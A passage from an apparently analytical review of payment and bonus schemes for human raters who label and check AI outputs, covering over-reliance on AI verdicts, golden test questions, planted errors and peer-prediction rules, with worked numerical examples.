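| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
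| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Of the nine forms of assistance, only search results with quotations significantly improved overall accuracy. Neither search results alone (68.7% accuracy) nor two opposing arguments from the AI (64.9%) had much effect.

Raters who saw no AI output still reached the same verdict as the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 39% when it was wrong. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised both figures by about 15 percentage points. If we treat agreeing with the AI as the response, raters' d' for telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones rose only slightly, from about 0.85 to 0.95, but their threshold for agreeing fell. Seeing quotations without a verdict helped raters more in telling right from wrong, raising d' to about 1.2.

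The team then offered new raters in each of these three conditions a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right. The bonus made raters slower but not significantly more accurate overall. Accuracy rose from 67.3% to 68.9% without assistance, fell from 73.3% to 72.4% with search results and quotations, and fell slightly when raters saw the reasoning and verdicts.

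The bonus did help unassisted raters with the sentences that the AI got wrong, which people also found harder. They got 67.1% of these right, compared with 61.4% without a bonus, though the difference was only just statistically significant. Their overall accuracy rose much less because they did no better on the other sentences.

The accuracy bonus did not reduce over-reliance on the AI. When the AI was wrong, seeing its reasoning and verdicts cut the odds of a correct answer by 54% without a bonus and by 67% with one. Raters who wanted to be right may have seen the AI's verdict as good evidence.

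Search results and quotations improved accuracy by 6.0 points without a bonus but by only 3.5 points with one, and the smaller improvement could be due to chance. Jain and colleagues suggest that this kind of assistance may be less useful to better raters. The bonus results support this only weakly, because the two improvements differ by less than one standard error and the team ran the assisted bonus groups a week after the others. A later round of the experiment supports it more strongly. By then the raters had more practice and judged 74.1% of the same sentences correctly without help. Quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered it to 70.0%.

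The bonus was large, but because it had an 80% accuracy cut-off, a rater's chance of earning it depended partly on how many sentences they rated. A rater who is right 69% of the time has a 40% chance of reaching 80% on six sentences, but only a 14% chance on 14 sentences, about the number that raters completed in an hour. Working slowly could therefore improve a rater's chances even if the extra time did not make them more accurate.

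### Saying "I don't know"

Many labelling tools let raters skip an item or say that they cannot judge it. Raters then have a threshold for answering at all, which is how confident they must be before they commit themselves. Suppose a right answer earns 10 cents, a wrong one costs 10 cents and declining to answer earns nothing. With a probability p of being right, answering is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents

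on average, so a person who wants to earn the most should answer only when p is above 50%. If wrong answers cost nothing, there is no financial reason to decline.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Several of the experiments used these payments. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could ask an AI for advice. The researchers chose questions that this AI nearly always got wrong, but did not tell participants this.

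The 812 participants in Study 2 read the payment rule once and rated their confidence after every question. The 843 participants in Study 3 saw a reminder of the rule with each question and did not rate their confidence. The table shows shares of all questions.

| Study | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI available | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
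| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |

Access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in Studies 2 and 3. Money had no significant effect on the number of these answers in Study 2, but increased it in Study 3, with or without AI advice.

Without AI, the increases of 4 and 9 points in the two studies have wide enough margins of error that the difference between them could be chance. With AI available, the difference between the studies is too large to be chance. The reminders are a likely reason, but removing the confidence ratings may also have mattered. Even with no money at stake, and so no reminders, people without AI declined 32% of questions in Study 3 and only 17% in Study 2. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking for confidence encouraged people to guess. A labelling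 project that asks raters how sure they are may therefore get fewer skipped items.

The team suggests that a fluent AI answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. Another explanation is that the threshold stayed the same and people became more confident. When money was at stake in Study 2, average confidence was 38 out of 100 without AI and 74 with it. Someone who believes they have a 74% chance of being right should answer under this payment rule. Participants also got no feedback and had little reason to expect the AI to be such a poor adviser. The team found that newer models often got most of the questions right.

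Either way, the answers were costly. In Study 3, people with AI and money at stake answered 92% of questions, and only 17% of those answers were right. Under the payment rule, the average participant with AI would lose 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for someone without it.

Paying people for accuracy made them rely on the AI less. In Study 3 they asked for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3, and gave more correct answers. In a fourth study, where the advice appeared automatically, payment still raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%. These payments worked better against bad advice than the bonus for fact-checkers did. They applied to every answer and penalised mistakes. The advice was also almost always wrong, so any move away from it was likely to help.

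### Maths questions with a chatbot

When the AI is usually right, a bonus can improve accuracy without making people more sceptical of it. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer multiple-choice questions from a standard test of language models, both on their own and after talking to a chatbot. Before the main study, they ran one pilot with 100 people who earned a flat $5.00, and another with 60 people who could also earn $0.10 for each correct answer.

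Accuracy on the maths questions was about 3 percentage points higher in the pilot with the bonus. The team compared 27 combinations of question set, chatbot and way of answering, and accuracy was higher in the bonus pilot in 19 of them. If the combinations were independent, chance alone would produce 19 or more about 3% of the time. But the combinations shared participants, and the team did not randomly assign people to the two pilots, so this is only weak evidence that the bonus caused the improvement.

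The team mainly wanted to check that a bonus would not lead people to cheat with outside tools. In the bonus pilot, people replaced a wrong answer with a right one after using the chatbot in 66 cases, and in 63 of those the new answer matched the chatbot's. For these people, following the AI was usually the way to earn the bonus.

### Why bonuses become more expensive

As an assistant improves, an accuracy bonus gives raters less and less reason to check its work. Suppose the assistant is right with probability a, a check costs the rater c in time and effort, and a check always finds the error if there is one. The rater receives a bonus B for each correct answer. Copying earns aB on average, while checking earns B − c. The rater should check only if

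B − c > aB, or B > c / (1 − a)

If a check costs the rater $0.50, the required bonus rises quickly:

| Assistant's accuracy | Bonus needed per correct answer | Bonuses paid per error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $2.50 | $12.50 |
| 95% | $10 | $200 |
| 99% | $50 | $5,000 |

When the AI is right 99% of the time, the developer pays $50 an answer to get $0.50 worth of checking from the rater. The cost is the same if the developer grades only a random tenth of the answers, because the bonus on those answers has to be ten times as large.

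Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, made this argument in 2025 and called the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an organisation may respond by delaying better AI, accepting its occasional mistakes, or even choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Motivating people costs less if they can tell where the AI is likely to fail. In the fact-checking experiment, the formula gives a bonus of about $4.07 for the full set of sentences, but only $1.27 for the 280 on which the AI had low confidence.

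Whether a rater checks the assistant's work depends on how accurate they think it is. A rater who thinks that a 99% accurate assistant is right 90% of the time will check for a $5 bonus. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how such misperceptions affect effort. Many people also check without any bonus. For example, the fact-checkers who saw the AI's verdicts still rejected nearly half of the wrong ones. The formula therefore gives the bonus needed to motivate someone who cares only about money and effort.

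Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extend the argument to raters who choose how much effort to put in. More effort gives them a better chance of correcting an AI error, but each further improvement is harder than the last. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment needed to maintain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. For any other payment that depends only on accuracy, including random spot checks and some agreement payments, they prove that the payment must grow at least in proportion to ln(1/p) if raters value each extra dollar equally. This is a weaker limit, since when p falls from 20% to 1%, 1/p becomes 20 times as large but ln(1/p) becomes only about three times as large.

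Their proof assumes that one payment rule must work at every error rate. A developer who adjusts the rule to the error rate can offer much smaller bonuses. With a 99% accurate assistant, a rater who copies 100 answers has a 37% chance of getting them all right. A $79 bonus for a perfect batch is then enough to justify $50 worth of checking, which comes to 79 cents an answer instead of $50. But the developer would have to know all 100 correct answers, and a careful rater could lose the whole bonus through one honest mistake.

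### Planting errors in the AI's suggestions

Yin and colleagues propose a way to keep the cost down without verifying every answer. The developer turns a random share ρ of the tasks into "sentinels", where the AI's suggestion is wrong and the developer knows the right answer. Raters earn a bonus b only for each sentinel they answer correctly. Because they do not know which tasks are sentinels, they have a reason to check every task.

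In the earlier example, a rater who copies every suggestion now earns no bonuses, while one who checks earns ρb per task on average, at a cost of $0.50 per task. If 5% of tasks are sentinels, a bonus of just over $10 makes checking worthwhile. The developer then pays about $0.50 per task in bonuses, however accurate the assistant is on the other tasks. The same bonus on ordinary gold items with the assistant's usual suggestions would not make checking worthwhile, because a rater who copied a 99% accurate assistant would still earn 99% of the bonuses.

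When effort can vary, the rater increases it until a little more would cost as much as it adds to the expected bonus. In the simplest version of the model, effort e is the chance of catching an error, its cost is e²/2 and the rater values money at face value. The rater then chooses

e = ρb

A bonus of 16 on 5% of tasks gives an effort of 0.8, so the rater catches 80% of the AI's errors. The AI's error rate doesn't appear in the formula.

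The scheme fails if raters can recognise sentinels before doing any work. The developer can plant new errors, which are easy to produce but may look unnatural, or reuse real mistakes that people corrected earlier. Raters who only suspect that a task is not a sentinel still have some reason to check it. If a first look at an ordinary task makes them think it is 20% less likely to be a sentinel, their effort on it falls by 20% in the simple model.

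The model also assumes that the developer knows how raters value money and effort. Yin and colleagues combined the scheme with a method for choosing which items to label, and tested it on survey and protein data with simulated raters. The combination cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% on the survey data and 70% on the protein data. On the survey data, it still did better than the alternatives when raters made only a quarter to three quarters of the expected effort. Real raters may not respond to the bonus as the simulated ones did.

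A more serious problem for preference labels is that raters in the model never change a correct suggestion to a wrong one. In practice, a bonus paid only for catching errors gives raters a reason to reject suggestions on weaker evidence. When there are two possible answers, a rater who always chooses the output the AI did not recommend can collect every bonus without reading anything. The developer could prevent this by adding an equal number of test pairs on which the AI is right, with the same bonus. Always agreeing and always disagreeing would then each earn half the bonuses. If each type of test pair made up 5% of all pairs and the bonus were just over $10, checking every pair would again be worthwhile for raters, and the developer would pay about $1 a pair in bonuses.

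## Hidden test questions and pay contracts for preference annotators

Paying raters based on their answers to hidden test pairs helps only if the money makes them more careful. Researchers studied the effect of pay on people doing small online tasks long before anyone collected preference labels for language models, and they often found that higher pay did not improve the work.

### Pay and quality in earlier online work

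Mason and Watts (2009) found that people who earned more did more work but not better work. In one task, according to The Penn Gazette, participants put shuffled traffic camera pictures back in order. The magazine's report of a talk by Watts mentions a bonus for accuracy, but Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, describe a fixed payment for each completed task. They point out that people paid this way do best by handing in barely acceptable work and starting the next task. Participants who had earned more also thought the work deserved more, which may be why higher pay did not motivate them.

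Yin, Chen and Sun tied pay to results. In one of their tasks, people earned a bonus for spotting all five differences between two pictures. The size of the bonus, from 4 to 32 cents, had no detectable effect, but everyone did the task twice, and changing the bonus between rounds affected performance. Compared with people offered 4 cents both times, those whose bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents improved by 0.30 differences, and those whose bonus fell from 32 to 4 cents got worse by 0.62. People seem to have used the first bonus as an anchor for what the job should pay, so a project that cuts its bonus may get worse labels than if it had paid the lower one all along.

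*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) examined when bonuses help. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, 1,000 people were each paid $0.50 to proofread an article with 20 inserted spelling mistakes. Some could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. On average, they caught 1.3 more mistakes than people without a bonus. Giving everyone an extra $1 had the same effect but cost $1.50 per person, compared with $0.97 when the bonus depended on performance.

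The unconditional $1 probably worked because people feared rejection. A client on Mechanical Turk can reject poor work, which costs the worker the fee and damages their approval rating. When the team guaranteed the basic fee to anyone who found a single mistake, people without a bonus found 1.5 fewer. Ho and colleagues describe a worker who chooses the quality q that maximizes

p × P(base pay | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

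where p is the base pay, b is the bonus, c(q) is the cost of the effort, and the probabilities are the worker's own beliefs. If the worker thinks the base pay is certain, raising it gives no reason to improve. If poor work might earn nothing, higher base pay makes careful work more valuable. Annotators who fear removal from a project are in a similar position, so hidden test questions may make them more careful even without a bonus.

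A bonus of 5 cents, a tenth of the base pay, had little or no effect on proofreading, and raising the bonus from 50 cents to $1 improved it only a little. The pass mark mattered less, although requiring people to find every mistake did not clearly help, perhaps because some gave up. A vaguer target may have helped. People who had to find 25% of the mistakes that others found caught 1.9 more mistakes than people who had to find five, even though 25% of the 20 mistakes in the text is also five.

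The proofreading bonus did not penalise false corrections, so some of the gain may have come from people lowering their threshold and reporting words they were unsure about, rather than taking more care. Another of the team's tasks gives better evidence of effort. People judged whether 20 pairs of images were identical, and half of them were, so answering "different" more often would not have raised accuracy. Those who could earn a bonus for getting 80% right did better than every other group, including one guaranteed the same maximum pay.

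Bonuses did not clearly improve transcription of handwriting or heavily accented speech. Slower workers were more accurate in proofreading and image comparison, but not in these transcription tasks. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend a small pilot at fixed pay to see whether slower workers do better. The pilot is cheap, although people who choose to work slowly may also differ in other ways.

### Careful judgements and coin flips

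A proofreader's work has right answers. With preference pairs, careful people can disagree, and a developer can't judge one annotator by the finished AI system because its training mixes labels from many sources. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, start from a simple model of the annotator. With probability η, the annotator judges a pair carefully and prefers output A with probability p, the share of the whole population that prefers it. Otherwise the label is a coin flip. So

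P(annotator chooses A) = ηp + (1 − η)/2

If 80% of people prefer A, an annotator who is careful half the time chooses A 65% of the time. The developer wants to estimate η.

One way is to have an expert label some of the same pairs. If the expert prefers A with probability p_e, the two agree with probability

(1 + c̄η)/2, where c̄ is the average of 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½)

c̄ is close to 1 when nearly everyone, including the expert, prefers the same output, and close to 0 when opinion is evenly split. In that case, agreement is almost no evidence that an annotator was careful.

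The other way is to show annotators some pairs twice. Careful annotators contradict themselves on a share δ/2 of these pairs, and coin-flippers on half. The two answers match with probability

(1 + (1 − δ)η)/2

This has the same form, with 1 − δ in place of c̄. Repeated pairs therefore need fewer samples when 1 − δ is larger than c̄, which happens when each person's preferences are stable but differ from other people's. Using an expert takes fewer samples when nearly everyone agrees on the better output but annotators often change their minds.

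Suppose opinion on every pair splits 75 to 25, and careful annotators contradict themselves on 5% of repeated pairs. The last column shows roughly how many pairs a developer must check to distinguish an annotator who is always careful from one who is careful 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other.

| Comparison | Matches if always careful | Matches if careful 80% of the time | Pairs needed |
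|---|---|---|---|
| Expert whose opinions split 75 to 25 | 62.5% | 60% | 4,100 |
| Expert who always picks the more popular output | 75% | 70% | 860 |
| Annotator's own earlier answer | 95% | 86% | 110 |

If opinion splits 97 to 3 instead, an ordinary expert needs only about 120 pairs, and the advantage of repeats nearly disappears.

Liu and colleagues calculated the smallest possible error for expert checks on four real preference datasets. On three of the datasets, even a checker who knew exactly what share of people preferred each output would need to check 100 to 500 pairs per annotator. On the fourth, where most pairs had a clear winner, far fewer were enough. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, checking several hundred makes little sense, because the expert could do the labelling instead.

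Repeated pairs have weaknesses too. The developer can learn only the product (1 − δ)η from the match rate. An 86% match rate could come from someone who is careful 80% of the time and rarely changes their mind, or from someone who is always careful but contradicts themselves on 14% of pairs. The developer has to get δ from another source, and it may be large. In experiments reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences, which suggests that many had no firm preference to repeat. Annotators may also remember a pair and copy their first answer, and someone who always picks the longer output without reading either will match perfectly.

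### A bonus for passing or payment per match

Once a developer can measure care, it can pay for it. Liu and colleagues compare two simple contracts based on n checked pairs:

- Binary: base pay, plus a fixed bonus if at least k of the n checks succeed
- Linear: α + β × (share of checks that succeed)

They measure each against an ideal in which the developer can see η directly and pay for exactly the level of care it wants. Real contracts fall short because luck affects the results of checks, which makes pay uncertain. Most people dislike uncertain pay, so the developer has to pay them extra to accept it.

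Suppose an annotator is careful on 80% of pairs, and being careful on 81% would take extra effort worth 10 cents. With repeated pairs and the 5% contradiction rate above, the extra care raises the expected match rate by 0.45 percentage points, so β has to be at least $22 to make it worthwhile. With an expert whose opinions split 75 to 25, the match rate rises by 0.125 points and β has to be at least $80. If the developer checks 50 pairs, the standard deviation of pay is about $1.10 with repeats and $5.50 with the expert. The expert would have to check about 26 times as many pairs to make pay equally predictable.

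The amount that each check reveals about care is its Fisher information,

I = c² / (1 − c²η²)

where c is c̄ for an expert and 1 − δ for repeats, and η is the level of care the developer wants. Liu and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the developer's loss compared with the ideal shrinks in proportion to

1/√(I n log n) for the best binary contract

1/(I n) for the best linear contract

If the developer checks 10,000 pairs instead of 100, the loss falls to a hundredth of its size under the linear contract, but only to about a fourteenth under the binary one. No contract can shrink the loss at a faster rate than the linear one.

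The binary contract improves slowly because annotators adjust their effort to the pass mark. With more checks, a careful annotator is more certain to pass and so can take less care without much risk. The annotator settles just above the pass mark, where some risk of losing the bonus remains. Binary contracts were the best choice in earlier theory, but that theory allowed only a few fixed levels of effort, so annotators could not reduce theirs slightly.

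These results describe how the loss changes with n but don't give its size, so a binary contract may do as well when there are only a few checks. If annotators care only about their average pay, a linear contract reaches the ideal with a single check. Liu and colleagues tested the contracts in calculations and simulations, using real datasets to estimate how often people disagree, but didn't pay any annotators under them. Ho and colleagues' experiments used only bonuses with a pass mark, so they don't show whether people respond better to linear pay.

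### Choosing golden questions

Developers can avoid the problem of disagreement by using pairs with an obvious winner as gold items. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* gives two criteria for choosing them. The answer should be as certain as possible, so that a wrong choice indicates carelessness rather than a difference in taste. The question should also look like the rest of the work, so that annotators can't recognize it and save their effort for it.

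The paper proposes selecting the pairs for which a reward model's estimated preference probability is furthest from 50%. In most of six preference datasets, an existing reward model agreed with the recorded preference on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs with the most extreme estimates. GPT-4 had supplied the preferences in one of the datasets. A reward model's extreme estimates can also be wrong if the raters it learned from shared a mistake, such as favouring confident answers. The paper suggests having human experts check the selected pairs.

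The team ran its test on Prolific with 90 annotators, each judging seven ordinary pairs and two golden ones. The pairs came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of model outputs labelled for helpfulness and safety, and annotators picked the safer output in each. For 45 people, the golden questions were ordinary-looking pairs on which a reward model's confidence exceeded 99.99%. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select, a common attention check in surveys. In both groups, annotators who got both golden questions right earned a bonus of half the base payment. The instructions announced the bonus and said the test question would look similar to the others.

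| Golden questions | Accuracy on other pairs: passed both | Accuracy on other pairs: failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The team concludes that ordinary-looking questions identify good annotators better than questions that tell people which response to select, but the evidence is thin. Each person's accuracy was measured on seven pairs. The accuracy gap between people who passed and people who failed was 4.1 points larger for the ordinary-looking questions, which is less than one standard error even if equal numbers had passed and failed. One of the published instructions also told people to select a response that helps a user humiliate a former partner, although their task was to choose the safer response. A conscientious annotator could therefore fail that question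 by following the main instructions.

The results suggest that people who pass golden questions label other pairs more accurately, but they don't suggest that the questions or the bonus made them more careful. The seven other pairs were fairly clear, so we can learn little from them about accuracy on close pairs.

### How many test questions are enough

Two golden questions are too few to decide one annotator's pay. Suppose a careful annotator answers 85% of golden questions correctly, a guesser 50%, and someone who is careful half the time 67.5%. The table shows how often each would pass.

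| Pass mark | Always careful | Careful half the time | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 72% | 46% | 25% |
| 8 of 10 | 82% | 32% | 5% |
| 35 of 50 | 99.8% | 42% | 0.3% |

If a fifth of annotators guess and the rest are careful, 60% of those who fail the two-question test are careful people who were unlucky. With ten questions, the figure is still 43%. A developer who removes everyone who fails would lose many good annotators. The golden-questions paper recommends a few tens to a hundred questions. With a small set, annotators can also learn to recognise the questions and share the answers.

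The 50-question test separates careful annotators from guessers almost perfectly, but a pass mark still gives annotators a reason to take less care. Suppose full care over a batch takes effort worth $5 to the annotator, less care takes proportionally less, and passing earns a $6 bonus. An annotator who is careful on only 80% of pairs still passes 93% of the time, saving $1 in effort and losing 39 cents in expected bonus.

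Paying 29 cents for each correct golden answer removes this temptation, because the same drop in care would cost the annotator slightly more than the $1 it saves. But someone who guesses would then collect about $7 for 25 correct guesses, so the developer would have to lower the base pay to keep the total cost down.

### Careful raters with a different threshold

All these calculations treat poor work as random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that annotators' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets leaned systematically in particular directions, so even careless labels may not be random. A rater can also be careful and consistent but apply a different threshold from the developer's.

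Suppose raters flag harmful outputs, half the gold items are harmful, and every rater has a d' of 1.5. A rater who uses the developer's threshold of 0.75 gets 77% of the gold items right. A more lenient rater, with a threshold of 2.21, reads just as carefully but gets only 61% right. If the developer assumes that errors come from coin flips, it will conclude that the lenient rater is careful on only 41% of items. Checking the rater's answers to repeated items could lead to the opposite conclusion, because those answers may be perfectly consistent. Poor results on gold items together with consistent answers suggest a different standard or a misunderstanding, which the developer should discuss with the rater instead of imposing a fine.

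Pairwise choices cancel out a rater's general strictness, but not a lean towards one kind of output. A rater might, in Bradley-Terry terms, add one point to the score of any cautious reply. On a golden pair where the bolder reply is better with 99.99% certainty, this rater still chooses it 99.97% of the time and passes. On a close pair where the bolder reply leads by half a point, the rater chooses it 38% of the time instead of 62%. Golden questions with obvious answers are therefore almost useless for detecting a lean that reverses the usual choice on close pairs.

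Using close pairs as golden questions would expose the lean, but the "right" answers would depend on the developer's own threshold. Suppose the developer picks ten such pairs, marks the bolder reply as correct, and pays a bonus for at least eight correct answers. Careful raters without the lean pass 21% of the time, guessers 5%, and careful raters with the lean less than 1%. A rater who has worked out that the developer likes bold replies passes every time. The bonus pays raters to predict the developer's answers, and they will probably apply what they learn to the rest of the pairs.

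Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants from its raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists whether to remove annotators who give too many unexpected answers among the decisions developers must make, and notes that developers often don't state their reasons for such decisions. If raters are meant to apply a written policy, it is reasonable to pay them to match it, though explaining the policy would be fairer than making them infer it from a bonus. If the developer wants to know what people prefer, golden questions should test only whether raters are paying attention, because unexpected answers on close pairs are part of the information it is paying for.

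## Paying raters according to other raters' answers

Golden questions work only if somebody knows the right answer. For close pairs, a developer could instead pay a rater for matching another rater's answer. This rule, called output agreement, is the simplest kind of agreement payment.

Suppose a rater earns 10 cents for matching another rater's answer. A rater who prefers output B but expects 70% of the others to choose A earns 7 cents on average by reporting A and only 3 cents by reporting B. If 70% of raters prefer A, honest labels give A a Bradley-Terry lead of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If two-thirds of the raters who prefer B report A to earn more, A wins 90% of comparisons and its apparent lead grows to 2.20.

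For yes/no flags, the same incentive moves the threshold. Let H be the share of flawed outputs that other raters flag, F the share of good outputs they flag, and p the prevalence of flaws. A rater earns more by flagging an output if the chance that another rater flags it is above 50%. When H is above 50% and F is below it, the threshold that earns the most is

t = d'/2 + (1/d') ln[ ((1−p)/p) × (½ − F)/(H − ½) ]

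This is the usual formula for the best threshold, with other raters' behaviour in place of the costs of errors.

Suppose a tenth of outputs are flawed, d' is 1.5, and the developer asks raters to use a threshold of 0.75. If the other raters comply, they flag 77% of flawed outputs and 23% of good ones, and a rater earns the most by raising their own threshold to 2.21. If everyone does that, raters catch only 24% of flawed outputs. Even a rater who is certain an output is flawed then expects 76% of the others to pass it, so a rater earns the most by never flagging anything.

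Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) show in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* that thresholds can drift like this even when the two answers are almost equally common. In their example, items vary in quality around an average of 0, and raters see the quality with some error. The developer asks raters to answer "High" if their impression is above 0.1. A rater with an impression of 0.11 should say "High", but thinks there is only a 48% chance that another rater will, so "Low" pays better. Once raters just above the threshold switch, those with slightly higher impressions have a reason to switch too, and eventually everyone says "Low".

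Earlier theory missed this because it assumed that raters perceive only "High" or "Low". Averaged over everyone with an impression above 0.1, the chance that another rater also says "High" is 64%, so honest reporting appears to be in a rater's interest. The drift can stop if items fall into clearly separate groups. In the model with equal numbers of flawed and good outputs, a threshold midway between the two groups is stable when d' is 2, but not when it is 1.5.

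### Paying for a forecast instead of a match

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed a method called peer prediction. The rater still gives only a label. The developer uses it to calculate how likely another rater is to give each answer, then scores this forecast against the other rater's actual answer. With a logarithmic rule,

score = ln P(other rater's answer, given this rater's answer)

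In their example, half of all products are good. A good product makes a favourable impression on 85% of raters, and a bad one on 45%. A rater with an unfavourable impression thinks there is a 54% chance that the next rater's will be favourable, so paying raters for matching the next rater's report would reward a false favourable report. Under peer prediction, an honest report produces a forecast of 54%, which is what the rater believes, while a false one produces a forecast of 71%. The expected score is −0.69 for the honest report and −0.75 for the false one. The developer can convert these scores into pay by multiplying them and adding a constant.

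The developer has to know all these probabilities, and raters have to share the same starting beliefs and expect one another to be honest. The method also doesn't set a standard. Miller and colleagues want raters to report negative opinions "whatever threshold is in use".

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) does not require the developer to know the probabilities. Raters give their own answer and also predict what share of raters will give each answer. An answer then scores

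ln( actual share / average predicted share )

where the average is a geometric mean. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose 70% of raters choose A and 30% choose B. Those who choose A predict that 20% will choose B, while those who choose B predict 40%. The geometric mean of the predictions for B is about 25%, so B scores ln(0.30/0.25), or about 0.20, while A scores −0.05. People often treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think, so those who prefer B expect it to be more popular than those who prefer A do. A rater can therefore gain by reporting B even when they expect to be in the minority.

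The truth serum assumes that raters start with the same beliefs, and its guarantee requires a very large number of raters per question. Labelling projects rarely have more than a few.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method with real money. Participants said whether they recognised items such as brand names and scientific terms, a third of which did not exist. The scores heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise invented items, and people whose pay depended on the scores made fewer such claims. These claims are false alarms in signal detection terms, and a drop in false alarms alone could mean either that people became more honest or that they wanted to be surer before claiming to recognise anything.

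### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, make use of the fact that raters usually label many items. In the simplest version of their rule, a rater gains one unit for matching another rater on a shared item, and loses one if their answers on two unrelated items match:

payment = (1 if they match on the shared item) − (1 if they match on unrelated items)

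Two raters who pass everything always match on both, so they earn nothing. Raters who flip coins also earn nothing on average.

Suppose honest raters are right about 80% of outputs, whether flawed or good. Two of them agree on 68% of outputs. If half the outputs are flawed, their answers on unrelated outputs match 50% of the time, so they earn 0.18 per item. If a tenth are flawed, chance agreement rises to 62% and they earn 0.06. In general, raters with accuracy a earn

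2(2a − 1)² p(1 − p)

per item. (The paper's own formula leaves out the factor of 2, which does not affect its argument.) If only 1% of outputs are flawed, this comes to 0.007, so the developer would have to multiply the payment by about 25 to give raters the same incentive to make an effort as in an evenly split batch.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honest reporting form an equilibrium, meaning that no rater can gain by being the only one to change strategy. This equilibrium also pays raters at least as much as any other in their model. They assume that each item has a true answer, that raters who try do better than chance, and that raters do not know whose answers will determine their pay.

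Subtracting chance agreement also prevents the threshold from drifting until nobody flags anything. A rater now earns more by flagging an output if another rater is more likely to flag it than to flag a typical output. In the model with flawed and good outputs, the rater's best threshold is therefore d'/2, or 0.75 when d' is 1.5, however common flawed outputs are. When a tenth of outputs are flawed, this is the threshold of someone who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm. That may suit a developer looking for rare flaws, but the developer can't choose a different threshold under this payment rule.

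Frongillo and colleagues find the same inflexibility in their model, where raters end up calling half of all items "Low" even if the developer wants a stricter or more lenient standard. A version of the truth serum for small groups leads to the same threshold. To fix this, they suggest asking for ratings on a four-point scale, counting neighbouring ratings as a match, and again subtracting chance agreement. In one of their examples, about 30%, 50% and 70% of items end up below the three boundaries between ratings. The developer can then use any of these boundaries to convert the ratings into two labels. This result comes from calculations, and real raters might behave differently.

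### Payments for comparisons

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule requires unrelated tasks, but comparisons are often connected. Someone who prefers A to C and C to B will probably prefer A to B. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, use this connection to decide the payment. One rater compares A with B, another compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. If the first rater chooses A, the payment is

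- +2 if the other two answers imply the order A, C, B
- −2 if they imply the order B, C, A
- 0 if C wins or loses both comparisons

If the first rater chooses B, the signs are reversed.

Suppose every order of the three outputs is equally likely and each comparison is right 80% of the time. A rater who finds A better than B should then expect a 56% chance that C beats B and a 44% chance that C beats A. The rater earns 0.24 on average by reporting A and loses 0.24 on average by reporting B.

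Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under their payment rule for a broad class of models that includes Bradley-Terry. No other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy pays more, although reversing every answer pays the same. Their rule is also the only one based on three answers that makes honesty the best reply for every model in this class, apart from versions that rescale the payment or add amounts the rater cannot influence.

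They tested the rule on existing data in which 249 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. Over three-quarters of these people would have earned a positive average payment for their real rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. But nobody was trying to earn the payment, so the test doesn't show how the rule would change people's answers. They had also chosen people of the same sex and similar age and region, to limit differences in taste.

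Paying for simple agreement can also work for comparisons. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) pay raters for each pair of items that they put in the same order as another rater, and subtract the same amount for each pair in the opposite order. They prove that honesty is the best reply if nothing distinguishes the items beforehand and raters are more likely to see the true order of two items than the reverse, even if some raters are more accurate than others. Honesty also gives a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of pay as lying, so the result holds for people who dislike risk or must reach a minimum score.

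Paying for simple agreement therefore suits comparisons between two unlabelled outputs better than it suits harm flags. If neither output is the likely favourite beforehand, a rater who prefers one has reason to think others will too. With harm flags, "fine" is usually the most likely answer before anyone reads the output. Comparisons lose this advantage if raters learn which output comes from the newer model, because they may then expect others to prefer it.

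### Earning the payment without judging quality

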